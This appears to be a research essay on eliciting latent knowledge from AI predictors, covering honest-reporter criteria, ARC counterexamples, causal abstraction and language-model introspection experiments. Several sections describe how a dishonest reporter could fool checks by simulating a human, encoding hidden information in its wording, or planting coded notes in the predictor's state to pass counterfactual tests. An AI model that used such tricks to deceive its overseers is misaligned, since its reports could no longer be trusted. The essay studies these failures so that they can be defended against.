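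A system can hold different attitudes towards the same content, so finding the right content isn't enough. Chalmers stresses the difference between believing that a war has happened and having a war as a goal. The SmartVault raises a milder version of the problem. The predictor evaluates thousands of plans, most of which nobody will carry out. When it represents the diamond as gone, it is supposing that the vault follows a certain plan, and an honest reporter has to make that clear.

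It can also be hard to say what a representation is about. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to the information it carries, the way the system uses it, or both. These criteria can give different answers in the shortcut described earlier, where a predictor stops tracking the real diamond and reuses that part of its model for the fake one on screen. If content depends on what the representation correlated with during training, it is still about the real diamond and is now wrong, but if content depends on use, it is about the picture and is right. A reporter that outputs "the diamond is there" has therefore translated the predictor's belief on the first account and misread it on the second.

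### One theft, several verdicts

The accounts also differ on whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone in the ordinary hidden theft. In this case the predictor still tracks the diamond, and its latent state gives *d*, the probability that the diamond is on the pedestal, as 0.01.

| Account | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Would the forecast do worse if the diamond were there? | No, so this test gives no evidence of knowledge |
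| Nozick, read causally | If we put the diamond back and left the plan alone, would the predictor stop expecting it to be gone? | No, so it doesn't know |
| Demski | Does its view of the diamond match the facts across many cases? | Yes, if it is generally accurate, so it knows |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Does the predictor use *d* to make its forecast? | Usually, but hardly at all in this episode |
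| Chalmers | Does *d* carry information about the diamond and affect later processing? | Yes in general, so the predictor can represent the diamond as gone without having a mind |

Whether the model appears to use *d* depends on the case researchers test. In the open theft, raising *d* from 0.02 to 1 increases the predicted chance of seeing the diamond from 0.02 to 1. In the hidden theft, raising *d* from 0.01 to 1 increases that chance only from 0.9901 to 1, because the fake feed shows a diamond anyway.

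Most of this disagreement disappears if the owner asks about the feed. Lowering *f* from 0.99 to 0 cuts the predicted chance of seeing the diamond from 0.9901 to 0.01, so the predictor is using *f* in this episode. The comparison of losses also shows that it took the fake into account. The predictor still fails to count as knowing only under the causal reading of Nozick, which would also exclude nearly every forecast from knowledge.

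Christiano and colleagues could start work without a definition of knowledge because they use cases as clear as this one to show that a method fails. They would count it as significant progress if a method did well enough that people had to argue about what the model "really" knew. Until somebody solves the problem, they expect to rely on human judgement.

This is a good defence of the builder-breaker game, but it is less helpful for a method that survives it. A guarantee has to cover every case where the model knows better, so anyone offering one must say whether it covers cases like the missing diamond.

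## Must the report change when the model's picture of the world changes?

The direct translator and the human simulator agree wherever people can check their answers, but they read different parts of the predictor. A change in the predictor's latent state may therefore alter one reporter's answer but not the other's. This suggests a stricter requirement than accuracy on cases people can check. The report should change when the model's representation of a fact changes, but not when only a human's opinion would change.

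To state this exactly, write *R*(*q*, *z*) for the reporter's answer to question *q* when it reads latent state *z*. Let *F*(*q*, *z*) be the answer that *z* represents as true, *O*(*z*) the footage that people will see, and *H*(*q*, *O*(*z*)) the answer a person would give after seeing it. For the direct translator, *R* = *F*. For the human simulator, *R* = *H*. An honest reporter must meet two conditions for any pair of states *z* and *z*′:

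1. *Responsiveness.* If *O*(*z*) = *O*(*z*′) but *F*(*q*, *z*) ≠ *F*(*q*, *z*′), then *R*(*q*, *z*) ≠ *R*(*q*, *z*′).
2. *Steadiness.* If *F*(*q*, *z*) = *F*(*q*, *z*′), then *R*(*q*, *z*) = *R*(*q*, *z*′), even if *H*(*q*, *O*(*z*)) ≠ *H*(*q*, *O*(*z*′)).

Responsiveness resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition, but it compares the report with what the model represents instead of with the world.

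The three episodes from the SmartVault example test each condition. The person must judge from the footage alone whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

| Comparison | Footage shows | Model represents | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe episode and hidden theft | Diamond in both | There, then gone | Yes, then no | Yes in both, so it fails responsiveness |
| Open theft and hidden theft | Empty pedestal, then diamond | Gone in both | No in both | No, then yes, so it fails steadiness |

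Steadiness is a very strong condition. Suppose a steady reporter answers correctly about one safe episode and one open theft. Every other state represents the diamond as either there or gone, so the reporter must give the same answer as it gave for the matching episode. It will therefore report hidden thefts honestly too. These two conditions define honest reporting but don't provide a way to test for it, because nobody can sort the unlabelled states by what they represent, and sorting them is the reporter's job.

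A test needs pairs of states whose difference people already understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for two episodes with nearly identical plans and footage, where tampering is obvious in only one, perhaps because the fake recording flickers once. A reporter that mentions tampering only when there is a flicker is probably responding to what a person would notice. But such pairs may be rare, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent across any comparison people can make.

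### Why rewarding variable answers fails

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest tried to use responsiveness alone. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or change readily when the predictor's state changes.

The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed, a number that determines a computer's "random" choices. The reporter computes what a person would think possible after seeing the footage, and how likely the person would think each possibility is. It uses the seed to pick one according to those probabilities, then answers every question as if that possibility were real.

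Suppose the vault carries out 10,000 complicated plans and the footage shows the diamond every time. The owner can't follow the plans, and thinks there is a 5% chance each time that tampering has hidden a theft. In fact, there are 100 hidden thefts. The reporter scrambles all the values in the latent state into a number from 0 to 99. If the number is below 5, the reporter describes a world with a fake feed and a stolen diamond. Otherwise, it describes a safe vault.

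| Reporter | "No" in the 100 hidden thefts | "No" in the 9,900 safe episodes | Variance of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random-seed reporter | About 5 | About 495 | 0.0475 |

The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "no" answers. A reward based on variance would favour the random-seed reporter over the direct translator by almost five to one. Yet only 5 of the random-seed reporter's 500 "no" answers are right. That is 1%, the same as the rate of theft among all the plans, so its "no" answers don't help to identify thefts. A reward for sensitivity to the predictor's state has the same problem, because changing the voltage on some unrelated wire could change the number this reporter uses.

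Other simple checks won't expose this reporter. It bases its answers on one complete possible world, so they are consistent with each other. The same state always produces the same number, so asking twice gives the same answer. In training, people label only simple plans where they are sure what happened, which leaves the reporter one possibility to choose from. And if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, the random-seed reporter will be simpler and faster too. But it badly violates steadiness. Its answers for two of the safe episodes differ about 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), although the diamond is there in both.

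Some entrants proposed rewarding useful answers instead, for example by having a second AI model use them to guess the predictor's internal values. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could pass this information in code, perhaps by varying its wording or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that nobody can settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Some entrants tried to prevent this, but the center could still imagine cases where a reporter hides information in its choice of which plausible world to describe.

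### Matching changes in two models

A better test would check that an answer changes in the right way, but that requires an account of what makes a translation correct. Christiano and colleagues offer a rough account. The predictor and the person both forecast well, so each of their models must correspond to reality somehow. A correct translation would go from the predictor's model to reality, and then to the person's model. Christiano and colleagues admit they can't specify this correspondence precisely.

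In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski explores counterfactual correspondence. Two models correspond in this sense if the consequences of a change made in one are mirrored in the other. Suppose the owner believes that lifting the diamond releases a pressure plate, which sets off an alarm. A proposed translation matches three of the predictor's nodes to the diamond, the plate and the alarm. To test it, we set the "diamond" node to "gone" and check that the other two change. We then restore the diamond, set the "alarm" node to "ringing", and check that the other two stay as they were. A translation that confused the diamond with the alarm would fail, because changing the node it matches to the diamond would not change the plate node.

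The predictor may understand causes better than the owner does, so an honest translation won't always match the owner's beliefs. Demski suggests comparing the reporter's story with several causal models that the owner thinks possible, and averaging the mismatches, weighted by how likely the owner thinks each model is. A reporter whose story fits only very improbable models is probably a bad one.

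The simplest version of this idea assumes that the parts of the predictor affect one another in the same way as the parts of the world they represent. Some computer models work this way. If you change the air pressure at one point in a hurricane simulation, the effects spread through the program much as they would through a real storm. If all models worked this way, we could find where a predictor represents a hurricane by looking for computations whose parts interact like the parts of a human's model of a hurricane.

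When the predictor infers a cause from its effect, the order of its computation no longer matches the order of events in the world. Suppose the footage so far shows a broken window, and the predictor concludes that there is a robber. The robber broke the window, but the predictor starts with the window and infers the robber from it. Deleting the broken window from the input would make the predictor assign a lower probability to a robber, but repairing the real window wouldn't change whether a robber is there.

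Whether a change spreads through the calculation as it would in the world depends on the method used, even for the same Bayes net. One method starts with the nodes that have no causes and follows the arrows, picking a random value for each node in turn. Changes then spread from cause to effect, as in the world. Another method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts with a guess for every node and repeatedly revises each one to fit its neighbours, including its causes and effects. A change to one node can then spread backwards to its causes, or disappear when that node is next revised.

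Demski concludes that we need to know what the predictor thinks would follow from a change in the world, which may differ from what happens when we alter the predictor's internals. But learning this requires translating the predictor's beliefs, which is the original problem. Demski proposes making the reporter describe the changes as well as the facts.

### Letting the reporter define the change

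This proposal won one of the Alignment Research Center's prizes. The center describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose an episode and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Pick one question and a different answer to it. The person can suggest the new answer, or a computer can choose it at random.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
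4. Recompute everything that lies downstream of the change in the predictor's computation, including the footage.
5. Ask the reporter a range of questions about the new state.
6. Have the person judge whether the answers are plausible, given the change they know about. Training then penalises the reporter for implausible answers.

In Demski's original version, the reporter also works out how to modify the predictor in step 3. In step 5, the reporter receives no notice of the change and must answer each question without information about the others. It can detect the change only by reading the predictor's state.

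Suppose the diamond stays on its pedestal all day, and the person asks what would follow if it were gone at noon. With the direct translator, the smallest change needed is to the predictor's record of where the diamond is at noon. Recomputing from that change removes the diamond from the rest of the day and from the footage, so the reporter's answers make sense.

The human simulator's answers depend only on the plan and the footage, so the smallest change that makes its answer "no" is to erase the diamond from the footage at noon. Nothing else in the predictor depends on those frames, so the footage for one o'clock still shows the diamond. The reporter answers that the diamond is back and that nobody has been in the room, which the person can see is unlikely.

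A more capable human simulator might be able to change the predictor's record properly but still answer questions by simulating a person. In one episode, a robber has probably replaced the camera feed with a recording, but the bolted door has kept the diamond safe. The probability of a fake feed, *f*, is 0.99, and the probability that the diamond is there, *d*, is 0.98. The person asks the reporter to suppose that the diamond is gone, and the reporter lowers *d* to 0.01. The probability that the camera will show a diamond, *f* + (1 − *f*) × *d*, only falls from 0.9998 to 0.9901. Asked about the new state, the direct translator says that the diamond is gone. The human simulator says that it is there, because a person watching the footage would see a diamond. The person asking knows this is wrong because they chose the supposition.

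The proposal's main attraction is that a person can specify that the diamond is gone without knowing how anyone could have taken it. A trusted operator who stages thefts can label only the kinds of theft they know how to carry out.

But plausibility is a weaker standard than truth, and some of what the predictor knows will sound unlikely to people. Demski accepts that the human model isn't a gold standard, but expects a comparison with it to give some useful information when the truth isn't available.

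### Three ways the procedure can fail

Making the right change is much easier if each answer depends on a fixed set of values in the latent state. The Alignment Research Center doubts this will hold in general. A predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in its own internal language, adding each claim as it infers it. Where it stores a fact about the diamond would then depend on what else it had inferred, and in what order. Other claims in the list might also rely on that fact, such as "the pressure plate is down" and "the robber's pack is empty". Changing only the claim about the diamond would make the list inconsistent, and even an honest reporter could then give implausible answers.

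Recomputing downstream values can give the wrong answer when the predictor infers causes from their effects. Suppose the person asks what would have happened without the robber in the episode with the broken window. The window would have stayed intact. But the predictor processed the footage of the window before concluding that there was a robber, so if we remove the robber and recompute only the later values, the window stays broken. If we instead rerun the whole inference, the predictor will infer the robber again from the broken window, undoing the change.

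A more serious problem is that a reporter can use the latent state to store information for its own later use. Demski describes a reporter that mostly ignores the predictor but records any requested change in one section of the latent state. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar reporter, which checks a part of the predictor's computation called the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded description of a change, then simulates a person who has been told about that change.

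Suppose that properly removing the diamond from the predictor's picture of the world means changing 40 values, while writing "the diamond is gone" in the signal means changing only three. A search for the smallest change will find the message instead of the removal. The reporter then gives the answers an informed person would expect, so it passes every check. In normal use, the signal contains no such message, and the reporter is an ordinary human simulator that will miss the next hidden theft.

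This reporter responds to changes in the latent state, but only to artificial ones that people make when testing it. A reporter must also respond to differences between states that arise naturally, such as those of a safe episode and a hidden theft. A test based on artificial changes is good evidence only if the reporter treats both kinds of change the same way.

### Attempts to remove the note

Demski points out that such a reporter would look suspicious because it checks the same place whatever the question. An honest reporter would usually look at different parts of the predictor for different questions. We could penalise reporters that keep checking one place, but a reporter might learn to spread its notes across the state.

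Another possible repair is to add a little random noise to the predictor after making the change, which might scramble any note. We could repeat this many times and penalise reporters whose answers change more often in altered episodes than in real ones. But a reporter can protect its note by storing several copies. If noise ruins each copy one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance that it ruins most of nine copies is less than one in a thousand. The noise could also harm the direct translator by changing the facts it reads, while a reporter with a well-protected note would answer as before.

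Limiting the size of the change makes matters worse on its own, because a short note is smaller than a real change. The limit is more useful when combined with noise, because noise forces the reporter to copy the note and each copy adds to the size of the change. But nine copies of a three-value note take up 27 values, still fewer than the 40 needed for the honest change. The more widely the predictor spreads its knowledge, the more room there is for a note that is robust to noise but smaller than the honest change.

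A limit also doesn't guarantee a small change if the reporter makes the change itself. If asked to suppose that the diamond is gone, the reporter could alter the footage to show an obvious robbery. A simulated person watching that footage would then give all the right answers. Even with a penalty for larger changes, training might favor this one if the plausible answers improved the reporter's score enough.

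We could also train several reporters separately, have one make the change, and question another. If the second reporter can't read the first one's code, it won't have access to what the person knows, and a human simulator will give an implausible answer. That answer won't show which reporter is at fault, but penalising both would still favour honest reporters across many different pairings. This fails if the reporters learn the same code or can work out each other's, and similar training could easily lead to similar codes.

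The Alignment Research Center notes that choosing reporters that agree with one another can help only if some of them are already direct translators. If training tends to produce one kind of human simulator, those simulators will agree with one another, and selecting for agreement may favor them over the direct translators.

These repairs could make notes harder to use, which may be worthwhile in practice. None of them excludes notes in the worst case.

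### When any translation will match

Judging a translation by whether changes match raises a more general problem. Demski mentions a long-running argument in philosophy about when a physical object carries out a computation. Critics of the idea that computation makes something real or conscious argue that, under any reasonable definition, every computation would be happening everywhere. Demski thinks a careful definition can avoid this, but one that allows any translation at all risks the same problem for neural networks.

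*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a formal way of matching changes in a network to changes in a simpler algorithm. Researchers look for a reversible map from the values in a layer of the network to a new set of variables, and assign some of those variables to each step of the algorithm. If the match is good, changing the variables assigned to a step should have the same effect on the output as changing that step in the algorithm.

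One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and then it outputs the other person's name. To test a map, the researchers take the variables that stand for this step from a sentence where the first person is the giver, and insert them while the network is processing the sentence about Ana and Ben. They then convert the variables back into network values and run the remaining layers. The algorithm would now answer "Ben", so the network should too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

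Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's values, a perfect match exists between a network and any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For any output, some setting of each layer will produce it.
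- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The map can then work roughly like a lookup table. When a test combines variables from two inputs, the map converts that combination into whatever network values produce the algorithm's answer. The network's answer then matches the algorithm's, whether or not the network normally works anything like the algorithm.

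The experiments show that training can find such maps even for networks that can't do the task. The sentence task was tested on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned it. But powerful non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size when their weights were still random. For the largest model, the most powerful map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. In these cases, much of the computation attributed to the network must come from the map.

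Training doesn't always find a match that the theorem allows. On another task, which involves comparing pairs of inputs, one algorithm copies the first input and then works out the answer. Even the non-linear maps reached only about 50% accuracy with this algorithm. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, because the information they needed seemed to be in the network.

In ELK, the reporter serves as the map. If the reporter can be any function of the latent state, matching every change in a person's model isn't evidence that the predictor contains a similar model. The reporter that reads notes is a particularly simple example, since it supplies the human model and uses the predictor's state only to find out which change to simulate.

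One response is to restrict the map. Linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old values, gave more believable results on the sentence task. Their accuracy rose as the largest model learned to complete the sentences, and came close to perfect only once training had finished. However, it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may have been doing part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better match.

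Choosing how strictly to limit the translation's complexity is especially difficult for a worst-case solution to ELK. The predictor may represent the world so differently from people that an honest translation has to be complicated. A limit strict enough to exclude false matches could then exclude the direct translator too.

Testing the map on unfamiliar cases is another protection, because it can expose memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map using one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. But a reporter that reads notes doesn't have to memorise anything, and if its code can describe any change a person might request, it will also pass tests on changes it has never seen.

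## Do language models' reports follow changes made inside them?

The internal changes in the SmartVault examples are hypothetical, but researchers can make the same kind of change in a language model. The model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer to produce the next token. An activation intervention changes some of these numbers partway through and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.

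The most common kind of change is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. To make one for "bread", researchers can record the activations when somebody asks the model about bread, then subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. Adding this vector, scaled to a chosen strength, pushes the model towards bread. Interchange interventions, which Sutter and colleagues used to test their maps, copy activations from one run into another. Ablation removes part of the activations or resets it to a neutral value.

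### What would make a self-report genuine?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

1. *Accuracy.* The description is true.
2. *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. *Internality.* The state influences the description inside the model, and not through words the model has already written.
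4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before or while describing it.

If a model calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, its report is accurate but not grounded. If it infers that somebody is steering it because it keeps mentioning the sea, its report fails the internality criterion. The last criterion excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because an injected vector makes that word likely. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

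Grounding is close to the responsiveness an honest reporter needs, but none of the four criteria requires steadiness. A report could meet them all on one occasion and still change on another because the question came with misleading context. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) comes closer to requiring steadiness. It requires "I" to refer to the system producing the report, and counts it against a set of self-descriptions if they change with the framing of the question.

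In another respect, the list requires more than ELK does. The vault's owner wants to know about the diamond, so the model has to answer from its representation of the diamond but doesn't have to recognise that representation as its own.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials, he added a steering vector for one of 50 randomly chosen words. To succeed, a model had to coherently report the injection before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words.

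Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the nine Anthropic models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. The models often missed weak injections, and strong ones made them ramble about the injected concept. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

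The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". It also wasn't claiming an injection just to mention the word, since it still detected 18% of injections when Lindsey told it that it could answer "no" and then talk about any concept it liked. But it needed to know what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

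In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before that reply, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, didn't have this effect. The answer therefore depended on the model's earlier state as well as on the words in the conversation.

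### What are the models detecting?

An intervention can produce a correct report without the report depending on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, argue that naming an injected concept is therefore weak evidence of introspection, since a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. Detecting that an injection happened is better evidence because bread has nothing to do with injections, though they later added that even this might not avoid the problem.

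Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that they could notice an anomaly without reliably identifying it. The models often guessed a common word such as "apple". Such an alarm could still be useful to the vault's owner, who mainly needs to know that the ordinary explanation of the footage is wrong. But the experiment tested whether models could detect anomalies in their own activations, which is different from detecting that something is wrong in a vault.

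Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model towards answering "no". Injecting a concept activates many other features, which suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. These tests show that the report depends on a particular internal process and isn't just a general tendency to say "yes".

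They also show how much training affects what the model reports. Before the later stages of training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the finished model, removing the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So even when there is something to report, the model may answer "no" because of how it has learned to talk about itself.

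Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute that models are inspecting their internal states at all. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were "injected thought" and "no intervention", Llama 3.1 70B often answered "injected thought" on these trials. Given a third choice, manipulation of the text, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported either kind of manipulation. None of the three could reliably tell a change to its activations from a strange prompt.

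A similar problem arose in experiments where a model learned from examples to predict labels based on its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did about as well as the model. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. Like the human simulator, the model may have reached its correct answers using only information available to an outsider.

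Singh and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can never establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a second process that monitors the first. ELK doesn't need that second process, but their experiments are still relevant to it because they show how easily researchers can mistake a response to the input for a report of the model's internal state.

Some of the disagreement is about when the model is steered. The essay *Introspection or entropy?* accepts that injections sometimes cause models to report them accurately, but questions whether this is introspection. Researchers who ran one of the experiments it discusses replied that they steer only an early part of the conversation and stop before the model answers. The model must then rely on values it stored earlier, which makes it harder to explain a correct answer as the steering directly pushing the model towards certain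 words. According to Macar and colleagues, the model in that experiment, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, detected only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

### Do misleading examples change the report?

In the ICML workshop paper *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad (2026) asked three small open models to predict what they would say if steered towards joy, anger, fear or calm. Konrad came closer to testing steadiness by changing the examples in the prompt while keeping the named emotion fixed.

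For example, Konrad steers the model towards joy and records its answer to a question such as "How do you feel right now?", then does the same for anger. With the steering off, Konrad shows the model four earlier answers that it gave under anger, without saying where they came from, and asks it to predict its answer under joy. The score is the prediction's word overlap with the real anger answer minus its overlap with the real joy answer, each measured from 0 to 1. A positive score means that the prediction is closer to the answer for the wrong emotion. Each score below is an average over 240 cases, except in the last row, which gives the approximate score for a perfect prediction.

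| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Wrong emotion, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Wrong emotion, falsely labelled as the right one | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |
| Perfect prediction | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The misleading examples shifted all three models towards the wrong emotion, and eight examples generally had a larger effect than four. Correct labels removed most of the effect, while false labels restored it in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen. The two labelled conditions used a different answer format, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the first two rows.

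Konrad concludes that accuracy with one set of examples doesn't show what a report depends on, because a reporter that ignores the hidden state could give the same answers.

The argument is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Even without examples, the predictions were barely closer to the right emotion than to the wrong one, so they had little connection to the named state that misleading examples could break. Following a false label is also a reasonable response to false information. More importantly for ELK, the model wasn't being steered when it made its prediction, so it had to predict how it would behave under steering, whereas a reporter reads a state that is present. Konrad acknowledges that word overlap doesn't directly reveal a mechanism, and that the study covers only four emotions and three models.

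### Swapping the answer inside the model

A report should change in response to evidence but not in response to mere pressure. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests both requirements together, using puzzles with two possible answers where the correct probability of each is known. Suppose the clues favour A over B by three to one, and then a user insists on B. If the user is right 90% of the time, the odds become 3 × 1/9, or one to three, and the model should switch to B. If the user is right only half the time, the odds remain three to one and the model should stay with A.

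Qwen 2.5 7B gave in to pressure 77% of the time, but changes of style alone never affected its answer. To find where the answer is determined, Yang and Yeung took activations from a puzzle with the opposite answer and copied them in just before the model responded. At layer 24 of 28, this flipped the answer 95% of the time, compared with 3% when the activations came from a puzzle with the same answer. Just 16 directions in the activations accounted for most of the effect. Yang and Yeung call such a set of directions a coordinate, and found others for the model's stated confidence and for whether it adds a caveat.

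The answer and caveat coordinates are mostly separate. Changing the answer coordinate moved the answer by 0.63 on their scale and the caveat by 0.18, while changing the caveat coordinate moved the caveat by 0.87 and the answer by 0.08. Changing the confidence coordinate moved stated confidence by only 0.05, so there is little evidence that this coordinate controls confidence.

They then ran each puzzle a second time with the pressure removed but the evidence left in, and copied the late-layer activations from that run into the original one. With this change, the model resisted pressure and responded to evidence essentially every time in 300 puzzles. When they copied only the 16-direction answer coordinate, it resisted pressure 88% of the time and responded to evidence 90% of the time. After training only to resist pressure, the model responded to good evidence just 1% of the time. To use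 the copying method, someone must identify in advance which parts of the prompt are pressure.

Yang and Yeung claim that changing the answer coordinate is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs this coordinate or that no other would work. Wiping out layers 24 to 27 reduced accuracy to about chance, but so did removing a random set of directions of the same size from those layers. They tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports a similar limit. Copying extra coordinates changed a model's answers about unfamiliar subjects, but comparisons with coordinates fitted to shuffled labels did not show that the effect was specific to source authority, the property under study.

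The bigger limit for ELK is that the answer coordinate comes after the model's representation of the fact. A human simulator also computes an answer before giving it, so swapping that answer would change its report just as reliably, even though it never uses what the predictor represents about the room. A test for honesty would have to change the model's representation of the fact itself and then check that the answer changes to match.

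### From planted facts to inferred ones

In all these experiments, a researcher chooses the change. A steering vector for "robbery" differs from a predictor's own conclusion that a robber has covered the camera. The vector may carry other meanings, and it comes without the related conclusions that the predictor would normally have drawn, such as where the robber is standing. Lindsey acknowledges that it is hard to know exactly what a vector represents in a model, and that injection creates a situation that never occurs in training.

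This matters especially for detection, which seems to work by picking up activity that doesn't match its context. Facts the model has inferred for itself do match the context. For example, if a predictor infers from a plan that a recording will replace the camera feed, its activations contain nothing out of place for an anomaly detector to pick up.

Even if the ability did carry over, it would be too unreliable for the vault. If 100 of 10,000 plans involved hidden thefts and the model detected them at Opus 4.1's rate of 20%, it would miss 80, and a search for good-looking footage could pick any of those. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%, or about 300 false alarms among the 9,900 safe plans.

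Tests without injected states give mixed results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say about their own behaviour with what they do. On one test about discrimination, different models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.35 with the reporting model's own behaviour. This suggests that the models were largely giving a generic account of how a language model behaves. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), models working through problems rarely lowered their stated confidence when they made an error, but they did respond when researchers wrote a low confidence rating into the text.

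The evidence is more encouraging for states that training creates. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to choose according to certain preferences but did not train them to describe those preferences. Some models described them faithfully anyway. In those models, the preferences appeared to be represented in the same place as the machinery that produced the self-reports, which suggests that the choice and the description had a common cause. But the preferences were simple, and the models all came from one family. The method also distinguishes only between groups of models, so it can't yet establish whether a particular model's report is faithful.

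## Is logical consistency enough to pick out what a model knows?

A reporter trained on human labels learns the labellers' errors too. Another approach uses no labels and searches the model's activations for a feature that follows the same logical rules as truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard uses some of these rules, namely that a statement and its negation can't both be true and that one of them must be. If few features other than the model's beliefs follow these rules, searching for one that does might reveal what the model believes, even where people believe something else.

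### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) on this idea. They took yes-no questions without answers, wrote each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. To remove that difference, they subtracted the average "Yes" activations from those of every "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then turned each version's activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the version is true.

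Call these numbers *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". The loss for one question is

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term measures confidence and is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. The confidence term isn't enough by itself either, because a probe could minimize it by giving zero to both versions. Here are four possible outputs for the question "Are cats mammals?"

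| Probe | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fairly confident and right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Very confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Training adjusts the probe to reduce the average loss over all the questions. The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the third row, this average is 0.85, which means "yes".

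The wrong answer in the last row has the lowest loss because nothing in the formula refers to the facts. At best, CCS sorts the questions into two groups without indicating which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment scored better on the test questions, which requires labels. They suggested that conjunctions could in principle identify the "yes" group, since "A and B" is false whenever either part is false.

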